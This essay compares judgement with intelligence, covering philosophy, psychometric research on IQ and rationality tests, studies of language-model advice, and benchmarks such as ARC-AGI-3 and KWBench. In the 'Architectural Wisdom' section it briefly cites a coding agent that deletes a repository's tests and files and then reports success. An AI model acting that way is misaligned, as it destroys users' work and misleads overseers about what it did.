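Judgement in this sense takes effort, because somebody has to think about the payoff in every state. A bank that distinguishes 50 kinds of customer and 4 kinds of payment has 200 combinations to consider. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult. Knowing which state is coming helps only someone who knows what to do in it, and that knowledge is more useful if one can tell when the state has arrived. In a companion paper, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, they assume that people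 can learn a payoff only by experiencing the state, which is close to Aristotle's reason for doubting the young. They also note that prediction has little value if the same act turns out to be best in every state.

Like Savage's theory, the economists' version starts with the acts and states already on the table, so it covers less than problem framing does.

A machine might also learn the payoffs. If a bank's staff have always blocked payments once the chance of fraud passed 10%, an observer can infer that they treat a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a false alarm. A system trained on their decisions could apply the same ratio to new payments. The ratio reflects what the staff have valued, including any indifference to stranded customers, and doesn't show that they were right. But people also pick up many of their values from parents, colleagues and employers. Hume's point that values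 have to come from somewhere besides the facts doesn't rule out a machine acquiring them through its training or its instructions.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that putting the right payoffs into a machine would not be enough. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the subject of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at, and it covers both the rule-based programs of early AI and today's neural networks. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it is suited to the situation. He argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived approaches judgement.

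Smith's complaint is that a reckoning system manipulates symbols without any grasp of what they are about. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a blog review that quotes the book at length, gives his example of a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the file goes onto the wrong one. Smith's point is that the computer had no way to distinguish the user's particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive", so for the computer nothing had gone wrong.

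An engineer could have the computer check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could then forge the number, and a good enough forgery would fool a person too. For Smith, the person still differs from the computer because she knows that she wanted her own stick, that there is a fact about where her file went, and that her belief has to give way to that fact. He says that a judge "defers" to the world in this way and also cares whether her representations are right.

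Some of this now has a counterpart in software. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, runs its tests and changes its plan when one fails. It behaves as though the world takes precedence over its description. Smith could answer that this is still reckoning unless the agent cares about the program and not just the test result. That reply protects his distinction but makes it harder to use, because no behaviour would then settle whether a system has judgement. Drossbucket admits to a similar unease about when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is sketching an ideal. In the book, Smith likens judgement to phronesis and writes that it involves "wisdom, prudence, even virtue".

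Smith's standard is also high for people. An official who approves forms without thinking about the families they affect is reckoning, in Smith's terms, and she may well be doing her job adequately. If much skilled work is like this, machines' lack of judgement in Smith's sense will not prevent them from doing it.

### Does a good judge need a stake?

Judgement does not require a personal stake in the outcome. Courts remove judges who stand to gain from a verdict, and surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children. Smith himself calls judgement dispassionate. He and Aristotle require concern for how things turn out, which is different from having something to gain.

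If two advisers would give the planner the same advice in every possible case, the children would fare equally well under both, even if one adviser cared about them and the other cared about nothing. So caring can improve advice only by changing what the adviser says or checks in at least some cases. It clearly does this in people. For example, an official who is worried about a village may call the clinic a second time without being told to. A machine might also make the second call if its training had rewarded that kind of thoroughness, but we would need experiments to find out whether it still would in a situation unlike anything in its training.

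Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, believe that pattern recognition and abstract reasoning are not enough. They write mainly about soldiers, and one example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system may correctly identify him as a combatant but miss everything that would make a person hesitate. They argue that no training set could include every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. People can learn to notice such factors even when they are not looking for them, a sensitivity Wood and Rebera call "uncodifiable". They reason that if anyone could write it down as rules, engineers would probably have built it into machines.

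Like Dreyfus's argument, this last step is weaker against systems that learn. Language models are trained on a good deal of writing about soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot. Wood and Rebera have a fair case against a narrow system that only classifies targets, but their argument does not show that a more broadly trained model's output would leave out the fact that the man is bathing.

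They are more persuasive about responsibility. They argue that when a machine takes over a human role, it replaces only the function, and the responsibility passes to other people. They accept that a machine may do some tasks more reliably than a person and still be the worse choice overall because it cannot answer for the result. This concession matters because it means that performing well is separate from being responsible. A ministry might get better plans from a machine and still need a named official to explain to a grieving family why the clinic's vaccines had spoiled.

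Wood and Rebera even describe cases in which relying on a machine protects judgement. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They argue that a commander who expects more threats than she can think about properly should consider letting a system intercept missiles so that she can concentrate on the rest. She still has to judge her own limits, and they doubt that she could do this by following a general rule.

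Having to answer for a decision sometimes improves it. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead people to think more self-critically. Accountability helps most when people know beforehand that they will have to justify how they reached a decision to an informed audience whose opinions they don't know. When they know what the audience thinks, they tend to say what it wants to hear. Accountability therefore seems to work through particular habits, such as looking for objections early, and people can ask a system to follow those habits even if nobody would hold it responsible.

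### What ratings of advice can show

Several research groups have compared advice from language models with advice from people. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took 50 questions about social dilemmas from 10 advice columns. Each of 404 participants saw one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. They rated ChatGPT's replies as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful than the columnists'. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and replies of matching length, and got the same result. Participants could not reliably tell which reply ChatGPT had written, yet 77% said they would rather have a human answer their own questions.

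Studies of moral advice found a similar pattern. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong, without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those written by people on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. They were then asked to identify the authors and did better than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's answers were noticeably better. The human writers in that study were not experts, but *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as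 slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

A situational judgement test describes a situation, usually at work, and asks the test-taker to choose between or rate several responses. Experts have already agreed on which responses are most and least effective, and their judgements serve as the answer key. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave an established test of this kind to five chatbots and compared them with 276 people. Three of the chatbots (Claude, Copilot and you.com's assistant) did significantly better than the people, and their ratings of the options agreed well with the experts'.

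These models are all old now, and there is little reason to think current ones would do worse. The results are strong evidence that language models can say what thoughtful people say about familiar dilemmas. They are also strong evidence against the prediction that a system with no values of its own would give crass advice.

Ratings cannot show that the advice was good, though. Nobody followed it, so nobody found out whether the marriage survived or the employee kept her job. Readers may prefer advice because it is fluent or flatters them. Moral judgments, unlike weather forecasts, also have no independent record of results against which to check the raters. The situational test has a firmer standard, the consensus of experts, but a model can absorb such a consensus from text. Both designs also used problems that somebody had already framed. The letter-writer had decided which facts to include,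 and the test's designers had listed the options.

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom, which directs action, from what he called understanding, which covers the same matters but only judges what someone else says about them. By that standard, these studies test understanding, and the models have a good deal of it.

### Framing and accountability as marks of intelligence

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make values and accountability part of the definition of intelligence. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, not in the finished product. They call two systems that give the same outputs only "weakly equivalent", and strong equivalence requires their processes to match on seven features. One is value-laden framing, or deciding which problems are worth investigating and which moves are promising.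 Another is being answerable to other people, who may challenge how the solver framed the problem. The other five are trial and revision, returning to the same work over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, and being changed by the work.

Richardson and colleagues then assessed nine kinds of AI system, from simple prompting methods to agents that automate research. All nine showed at most the appearance of value-laden framing or accountability. Eight showed no sign of framing. The ninth kind, "AI scientists", ranks hypotheses, but Richardson and colleagues counted this as mere display because a person sets the objective and the criteria are fixed in advance. Four kinds, including groups of models that debate one another, appeared accountable without being so. When similar models debate, their answers are little better than those a majority vote would give.

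The paper classifies idealised types of system based on published work and reports no experiment. Its conclusion about framing follows almost directly from its rule that a system has not framed a problem if a person gave it its objective. The paper applies a looser standard to animals. Its biological example of value-laden framing is the selection pressures that define a "good" nest site, although bees did not choose those pressures. If bees still qualify when evolution sets their standard of success, the exclusion of machines whose standard comes from training needs an explanation.

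The proposed tests are more useful than the classification. In one, the tester gives a person or a machine a problem that is worded as if it had a single answer but contains too little information for one. The score depends on whether the solver notices this and considers other ways to frame the problem. In another, the tester disputes the solver's answer halfway through and scores whether the solver deals with the objection, gives in or simply writes more. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a solver could reach a worse answer by a fuller process and still score higher. A ministry that wants children vaccinated would need to know whether fuller processes lead to better plans, which the definition alone cannot establish.

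They also worry that if practical wisdom grows out of difficult, uncertain work, people who hand that work to an AI assistant may never acquire it. In one secondary-school experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems in mathematics, but scored 17% lower than other students once they lost the tool. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. However, Aristotle thought the young could master mathematics but not practical wisdom, and no adequately powered trial has measured the effect on skills such as recognising an ill-posed problem.

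### Attempts to formalise wisdom

*Architectural Wisdom* tries to build the questioning of goals into a machine. The paper argues that an intelligent system accepts a goal and optimises for it, while a wise one asks whether anyone should pursue the goal at all. Its example is a coding agent told to clean up a software repository, which deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. The paper proposes adding a layer above the optimiser that checks for effects on other people's interests and for irreversible harm, and makes explicit how far ahead to count consequences.

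The paper considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do all this anyway, because long-term effects and other people's reactions matter to almost any goal. It responds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips would turn everything into paperclips without making a mistake in reasoning.

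The thesis gives good support to the claim that intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. It is less useful for explaining the coding agent's failure, which looks like a misunderstanding. The person who asked for a tidy repository wanted to keep the tests, and an agent that understood instructions better would have known that without questioning anyone's goal. The proposed layer also needs a standard for rejecting goals, which it gets from "legitimate governance", meaning in practice from people. The paper openly disclaims giving a machine virtue, and its design would have the machine enforce values that others have settled.

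In *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025) tried to measure wisdom with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. They showed 13 pictures of everyday moral dilemmas, such as finding a wallet, to 100 people in India aged 10 to 39 and asked what they would do. The participants thought aloud as they answered, and the researchers searched the transcripts for phrases they took as signs of five components of wisdom. "I might be wrong" counted towards humility, and "I feel bad" towards empathetic action. A set of 21 rules combined the components into a wisdom score, which the system paired with a confidence score.

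The wisdom scores correlated at about 0.20 to 0.22 with established wisdom questionnaires and hardly at all with Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning. This is only weak support for the view that wisdom is something other than reasoning ability. A correlation of 0.2 means that the scores and the questionnaires share only about 4% of their variation, so the scores may not measure wisdom well either, and a noisy measure will correlate weakly with everything. The confidence score came from asking people how wise their decision had been, not how sure they were. Phrase counts are also easy to inflate, since any language model can write "I might be wrong" on request, and so can a person who does not believe it.

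## Whether intelligence tests already capture good judgement in people

If intelligence tests already captured good judgement, adding a test of rationality or wisdom would predict no more than an IQ score alone. The evidence is mostly correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The largest body of data is on job performance, which depends only partly on judgement, and includes test scores and supervisors' ratings for a great many workers.

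### How well intelligence predicts job performance

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, based on an analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. This is what one would expect if intelligence helps most in jobs where workers have the most to decide, but complex jobs also require more learning, which intelligence predicts well.

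The raw correlation in these data was 0.28, and John Hunter corrected it twice to reach 0.51. Supervisors' ratings contain a lot of error, which hides part of any real relationship, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.36. He raised it by a further 42% to correct for range restriction, because a test predicts less well among people who all have similar scores on it. Height, for example, predicts points scored less well among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall, than it would among adults in general. If employers have already turned away the low scorers, a test will look weaker among the remaining employees than it would among all applicants.

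Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, object that employers had not used the test to choose these employees. Choosing people by another method, such as an interview, hardly narrows the range of test scores unless that method correlates very strongly with the test. Hunter's correction would require a correlation of at least 0.80, but the highest that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50. They dropped the correction, combined several sets of studies and arrived at a correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance.

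Hunter did not know how widely scores varied among the applicants for each job, so he used the variation among employees in all the jobs together. Much of the dispute is about whether this was a fair substitute. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* defends correction and puts the typical spread of cognitive test scores in such studies at roughly 70% of the unrestricted spread. If that were true of every study behind the 0.31, a standard correction would raise it to about 0.42. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correction when they have the necessary information, but that studies often don't record how employers chose the people tested.

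*Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a lower correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support using the tests in hiring and admissions. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, some critics reject even the correction for measurement error, because estimating a "true" correlation between underlying traits assumes the test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

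The estimates from 0.22 to 0.51 mean that intelligence accounts for between 5% and 26% of the variation in performance. The rest includes effort, health, personality and luck, so it can't all be attributed to judgement. To show that judgement is something beyond intelligence, researchers need a measure of it that accounts for some of the remaining variation.

### What a second test adds

To calculate incremental validity, call the two tests' correlations with the outcome r1 and r2, and their correlation with each other r12. Together they account for this share of the variation in the outcome:

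R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

If both tests correlate at 0.4 with the outcome and at 0.5 with each other, one test alone explains 16% of the variance in the outcome (0.4²) and the two together explain 21.3% (R² = 0.213). The second test therefore adds about five percentage points.

The more two tests overlap, the less the second usually adds to the prediction. Schmidt and Hunter's figures illustrate this, even if their correlation of 0.51 between mental ability and job performance is too high. At 0.51, mental ability alone explains 26% of the variation in performance.

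| Test added to mental ability | Correlation with performance | Correlation with mental ability | Explained by both | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 40% | 14 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 33% | 7 |
| Integrity | 0.41 | 0 | 43% | 17 |

Job knowledge predicts performance better than integrity does, but it adds less than half as much to a prediction from IQ, because people with high mental ability also tend to know more about their jobs. The same may be true of judgement if, as the recognition view holds, much of what passes for judgement is knowledge of familiar cases. It could be a real skill, learned on the job, and still add little to a prediction from IQ because intelligent people had learned more of it.

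A test can also add to a prediction without measuring anything new. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, and half the variation in each set of scores is random error. The tests will correlate at 0.5. If the ability itself correlates at 0.57 with the outcome, each test will correlate with the outcome at 0.4. These are the same figures as in the first example, so the second test again adds five points, but only because averaging two noisy measurements cancels some of the error. A perfect test of the ability would explain 32% of the variation in the outcome on its own.

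Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, because the ratings measured temperature poorly. They found a spurious link of this kind in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

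Psychologists who control for an IQ score run the same risk. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two tests of a single trait that correlates at 0.5 with an outcome. Each test has a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable for the field and means that 20% of the variation in its scores is error. With 300 people, a researcher has more than a 65% chance of finding that both tests contribute significantly to predicting the outcome, and may wrongly conclude that they measure two abilities. A larger sample makes this mistake more likely because even a small spurious contribution becomes easier to detect.

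Structural equation modelling can remedy this by estimating the error in each test and allowing for it. Westfall and Yarkoni applied it to data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Under the usual analysis, the two questionnaires' measures of extraversion often seemed to predict behaviour independently of each other, but under the structural model they almost never did. Honesty-humility, a trait that only one questionnaire covered, still improved some predictions under the structural model, so the method can also support a claim to have found a new trait.

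### Tests of rationality and decision-making

Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) to measure what they believe intelligence tests miss. Some of its 20 subtests measure knowledge of probability and scientific method. Others measure what Ritchie (2017), in a review of their book about the test, calls "cognitive miserliness", the tendency to underuse slow, deliberate thinking. The rest cover unfounded beliefs, such as superstitions.

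Total scores on the test correlated at about 0.7 with scores on a short set of cognitive tests, so the two share roughly half their variation. According to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), scores on a shorter form with 11 of the subtests correlate at 0.97 with scores on the full test. A version with only probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlates at 0.79 with the other subtests, so someone who is good at these two kinds of reasoning will probably do well on most of the test.

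Some experiments separate intelligence from rationality more clearly. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich and West published by the British Psychological Society, lists several biases that are "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version of a problem. One is the framing effect, in which people judge a treatment more favourably when told it has a 75% success rate than when told it has a 25% failure rate. Another is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. If people see both versions of a framing problem, the more intelligent ones are better at noticing that their answers should match. When they see only one, they have no cue to check for bias, and their intelligence helps little.

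This is probably the best human evidence that reasoning ability does not ensure unprompted recognition. But the participants were university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, so reasoning ability and unprompted recognition may look more independent than they are.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, review another set of tests, which measure how well people follow principles of rational choice. In one task, which takes arithmetic and care, people compare five DVD players, each rated on four features, and choose the one with the highest average rating. In another, someone has paid $100 towards a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. The $100 is a sunk cost, which she cannot get back, so she should compare the $100 she still owes with the $90 and buy the ring across the street.

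Competence on these tasks correlates moderately with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) gave such tasks to a diverse group of adults. Those with higher scores reported fewer bad events, such as bankruptcy or type 2 diabetes, even after the researchers controlled for a matrix test, a reading test and social background. Competence is also fairly stable. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested people at 19 and again at 30, and found that their scores at the two ages were positively correlated.

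The remaining link with life events could be the effect Westfall and Yarkoni warn about, because a matrix score measures fluid intelligence imperfectly. Illness and bankruptcy can also follow from bad luck. The differences between age groups are harder to explain as measurement error. Older adults did worse than younger ones at applying rules like the one for the DVD players, as expected from the decline of fluid intelligence with age, but better at ignoring sunk costs. Two noisy tests of one ability should not show opposite trends. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that experience teaches people to worry less about losses, but caution that only studies following the same people over time can separate the effects of ageing from generational differences.

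Some experiments have tested whether practice at reasoning improves judgement. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe one in which training in core cognitive abilities improved decision-making competence more than practice at processing visual information quickly did. In another, teaching older people to ask themselves questions such as "what is the main information?" helped them apply decision rules more than general memory training did. A high-school history course that examined the decisions of historical figures also improved students' competence. Each result modestly supports the view that judgement can be taught, but the tests gave people the options and usually the criterion for choosing between them, so they did not measure framing.

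### Sternberg's managers and Gottfredson's reply

Tests of tacit knowledge have produced the most striking claims of incremental validity. Their format is much like that of the situational judgement tests on which some chatbots outscored people. Sternberg and his colleague Richard Wagner gave a tacit-knowledge test to 45 managers on a leadership course, who also took an IQ test and a management simulation. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who studies intelligence, criticised this research at length in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003).

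| Sternberg and Wagner's evidence | Gottfredson's objection |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge correlated at 0.61 with performance in the simulation, and IQ at 0.38 | The studies are few and small, and the reporting is selective |
| Tacit knowledge and IQ correlated at only 0.14 | The participants had similar levels of ability, which lowers correlations with IQ |
| Tacit knowledge predicts success at least as well as IQ | The evidence covers a few occupations, while a vast literature shows that g is useful in most jobs and in daily life |

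By the formula, the managers' tacit knowledge and IQ together explain 46% of the variation in performance. IQ alone explains 14%, so tacit knowledge adds 32 percentage points. Gottfredson's objection about similar ability does not remove this gain, because the other figures would still imply a gain of about 24 points if the true correlation between tacit knowledge and IQ were 0.5. Her objection to the small samples is more damaging. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 0.8.

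Psychologists have studied situational judgement tests in far larger samples. Sackett and colleagues put the tests' correlation with job performance at 0.26. Michael McDaniel and colleagues reported in 2007 that tests asking for the best response correlate at about 0.35 with cognitive ability. Together with the estimate of 0.31 for cognitive ability, these figures imply that adding a situational judgement test explains less than three percentage points more of the variance in job performance than cognitive ability alone. That gain is enough to interest an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but it is far smaller than the managers' 32 points. Part of it could also come from measuring the same ability twice.

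### Wise reasoning and simulated towns

The psychologist Igor Grossmann measures wisdom by asking people to read about a dispute, for example between ethnic groups or between siblings, and talk about how it might develop. Raters then score whether participants consider other points of view, admit the limits of their knowledge and look for a compromise. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues tested 241 Americans and found that those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being. This is evidence that the wisdom and intelligence measures differ, but it is weaker evidence that wise reasoning leads to better decisions, because people can be content without being wise.

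Grossmann's later work with Ethan Kross suggests that wise reasoning depends partly on the situation. People reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, but the difference disappeared when they thought about their own case as an outsider would. Their intelligence cannot have changed between the two cases. They could consider other perspectives but did not always do so, much as Stanovich would expect.

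In the 1970s, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues came closer to testing problem framing. They had 48 students each act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with around 2,000 variables, for ten simulated years. The students were told only to look after the town's welfare, so they had to decide what that meant and what to find out. Intelligence test scores did not predict who governed well.

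Later studies with simulations have mostly found a clear link between intelligence and complex problem solving. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 47 studies with 13,740 participants, Matthias Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was highest for tests made up of several small systems, which are more reliable than a single long simulation because one early mistake cannot spoil the whole score. Measurement error may explain why Dörner found no link. But the newer tests also specify which values to reach, so they are less ill structured than Lohhausen. Researchers improved the measurement partly by removing the need to frame the problem, so the higher correlation may reflect either the better measurement or the missing framing.

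The choice of intelligence test also matters. Some studies found that adding simulations of complex problem solving to a matrix test improved the prediction of grades. When André Kretzschmar and colleagues gave German university students a broader set of intelligence tests in 2016, the simulations no longer improved the prediction of school grades. The earlier gain probably came from aspects of intelligence that matrix tests measure badly.

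### What predicts good forecasting

Forecasting tournaments have an advantage over most tests of judgement, because researchers can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues looked at what predicted accuracy among 743 regular participants.

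Scores on Raven's matrices correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.23. The correlation was nearly as strong for political knowledge and weaker for open-mindedness. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor, at about 0.49. Working in a team also helped. In a separate analysis of the project's experiments, people randomly assigned to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning were 6 to 11% more accurate than those without it.

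The figure of 0.23 probably understates how much intelligence matters, since most of the volunteers were well educated and scored above the general population. Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better* reports that, in a broader sample of people over 50 in England, those in the top 2.5% for IQ made significantly fewer errors in estimating their own life expectancy. Frequent updating reflects timing as well as skill, because someone who revises a forecast the day before an event knows more than someone who guessed months earlier and never revised it. But a willingness to check whether an old estimate still holds is plausibly part of good judgement, and an hour-long IQ test gives people little chance to show it. The training result is more secure because it comes from random assignment.

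Even this research covers only part of judgement, because the organisers wrote the questions, defined the possible answers and set the deadlines. A planner could be excellent at estimating how many refrigerators will fail but never be the one to raise the question.

### What a correlation between people means for machines

Intelligence overlaps most with judgement when the task sets out the problem clearly, as in the CART's reasoning questions and the newer simulations, and least when people have to notice for themselves that they should think again. The overlap is large enough that a ministry hiring planners would do well to consider reasoning ability, but too small for it to consider nothing else. Almost none of these tests require people to frame a problem, so they don't establish how strongly intelligence predicts that skill.

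Psychologists study how people differ, so their data also contain very little about abilities that everyone shares. For example, almost every adult knows that a vaccine protects nobody while it sits in a locked cupboard. A test of this would not correlate with IQ or job performance, because everyone would pass, but a planner who lacked that knowledge would be useless. A machine could lack such an ability and still score well on every test in this literature.

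Skills that go together in people may not go together in machines, because the causes of the correlation may be absent. People who score well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at mental arithmetic, perhaps because good schooling and health help with both, but a pocket calculator is perfect at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Skills that diverge in people may also improve together in machines. As people age, their reasoning declines while they get better at ignoring sunk costs, but a machine does not age, and the same training might improve both skills.

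## Whether AI systems find the right problem without being told

Until recently nobody could check whether a machine with excellent abstract reasoning would also frame problems well, because no such machine existed. In ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on this test, at $0.52 per task.

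ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to testing framing. It puts the solver in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the solver must act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July.

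On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that treats all developers' models alike, so it is the fairer score for comparing models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

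A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 has worked out goals without being told them, which matrix puzzles don't require. But each game has exactly one goal, set by its designers, and responds to every move. The vaccination planner could interpret her situation in dozens of plausible ways, and she may not learn for a year that she chose the wrong one.

### Professional tasks with a misleading surface

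*KWBench* (Maloo, April 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether models recognize a problem unprompted. It gave 16 language models 223 professional tasks in fields such as acquisitions, pay negotiations, fraud analysis and clinical pharmacy. Maloo drew 185 tasks from real incidents and adapted 38 from existing benchmarks. Each task asks for an ordinary piece of work, such as an assessment for a committee, and most include raw documents. Maloo told the models only to be thorough and specific. They could run code on every task, so poor arithmetic should not explain their failures.

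In each task the obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis. For example, a head of sales celebrates closing an $85,000 deal with a financial company that employs 12,000 people. The file lists six enthusiastic contacts, all users or technical staff. As with the refrigerators, nobody mentioned the decisive fact, which is that the file lists no one from procurement, legal, security or finance, so the customer has not really begun the buying process.

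Maloo searched the files for hints and removed them. One contract review described certain terms as "Surprisingly loose", so he replaced the comment with the terms themselves. He also reworded facts that stood out from the surrounding text. The files still contain everything a professional would need, but nothing marks it as important.

A second AI model grades each answer against 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are core criteria, which mostly check whether the answer avoids a mistake that Maloo predicted in advance. Five more cover depth, and the last five cover the marks of expert work. An answer that meets all the core criteria gets

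score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g is the share of the depth criteria it meets and i the share of the expert criteria. With three of the five depth criteria and two of the five expert ones, it scores 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.71. If the same answer misses one core criterion, it scores zero. Maloo's reason is that some errors spoil everything else, as when a contract review overlooks the clause that makes the client liable.

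| Model | Tasks with all core criteria met | Average score on those tasks | Success per core criterion, if the five are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 82.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 84.1% | 73% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 82.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 76.6% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 12.8% | 75.8% | 66% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about five of every six tasks here, although it had solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Maloo's paper has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or other later models, so it cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

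The models' failed answers were often good in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 158 tasks but still met about 60% of the depth criteria on them. Maloo concludes that framing a problem and carrying out the work are separate abilities. He also points out that models that passed a task did about equally well on it, but this is partly because any pass earns at least 0.40.

### The engineer's performance plan

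All 16 models scored zero on one task that Maloo describes. In it, a manager has a senior engineer who is technically strong but has driven colleagues away. Human resources has approved a performance improvement plan, a formal document that sets goals for a struggling employee, and the manager asks the model to draft the goals.

The case file lists six incidents over four months, including public criticism of a colleague in a channel with 147 members. A table shows that the engineer alone maintains three critical systems, which he has barely documented. The file also records that he sued a previous employer for wrongful termination and settled out of court. His recent remarks include "My last company tried to push me out too."

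Taken together, these facts suggest that he may sue again and that the plan will then be evidence. Maloo derived the core criteria from what the engineer could argue in court:

- Every goal must depend on him alone. If he has to take part in code reviews, he can say that his colleagues refused to cooperate.
- Every goal must be something he plainly has or has not done, because he could call a standard such as "professional communication" biased.
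- Documenting his systems must be a main goal, since he otherwise keeps his hold over the company.
- The answer must mention the risk of a lawsuit and explain that the goals have to create a defensible record.
- No goal may rest on feedback from his colleagues, which he could dismiss as a conspiracy.

The models wrote conventional plans. They included goals that needed other people's cooperation and treated the earlier lawsuit as background.

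A goal that depends on hostile colleagues is good evidence that a model did not anticipate how the case would develop. Failing the criterion about mentioning the lawsuit is weaker evidence, because the manager asked only for goals, and someone who understood the risk might leave it out of a document that the engineer's lawyer could later read. The grader has only the answer, so it cannot determine whether the omission was deliberate.

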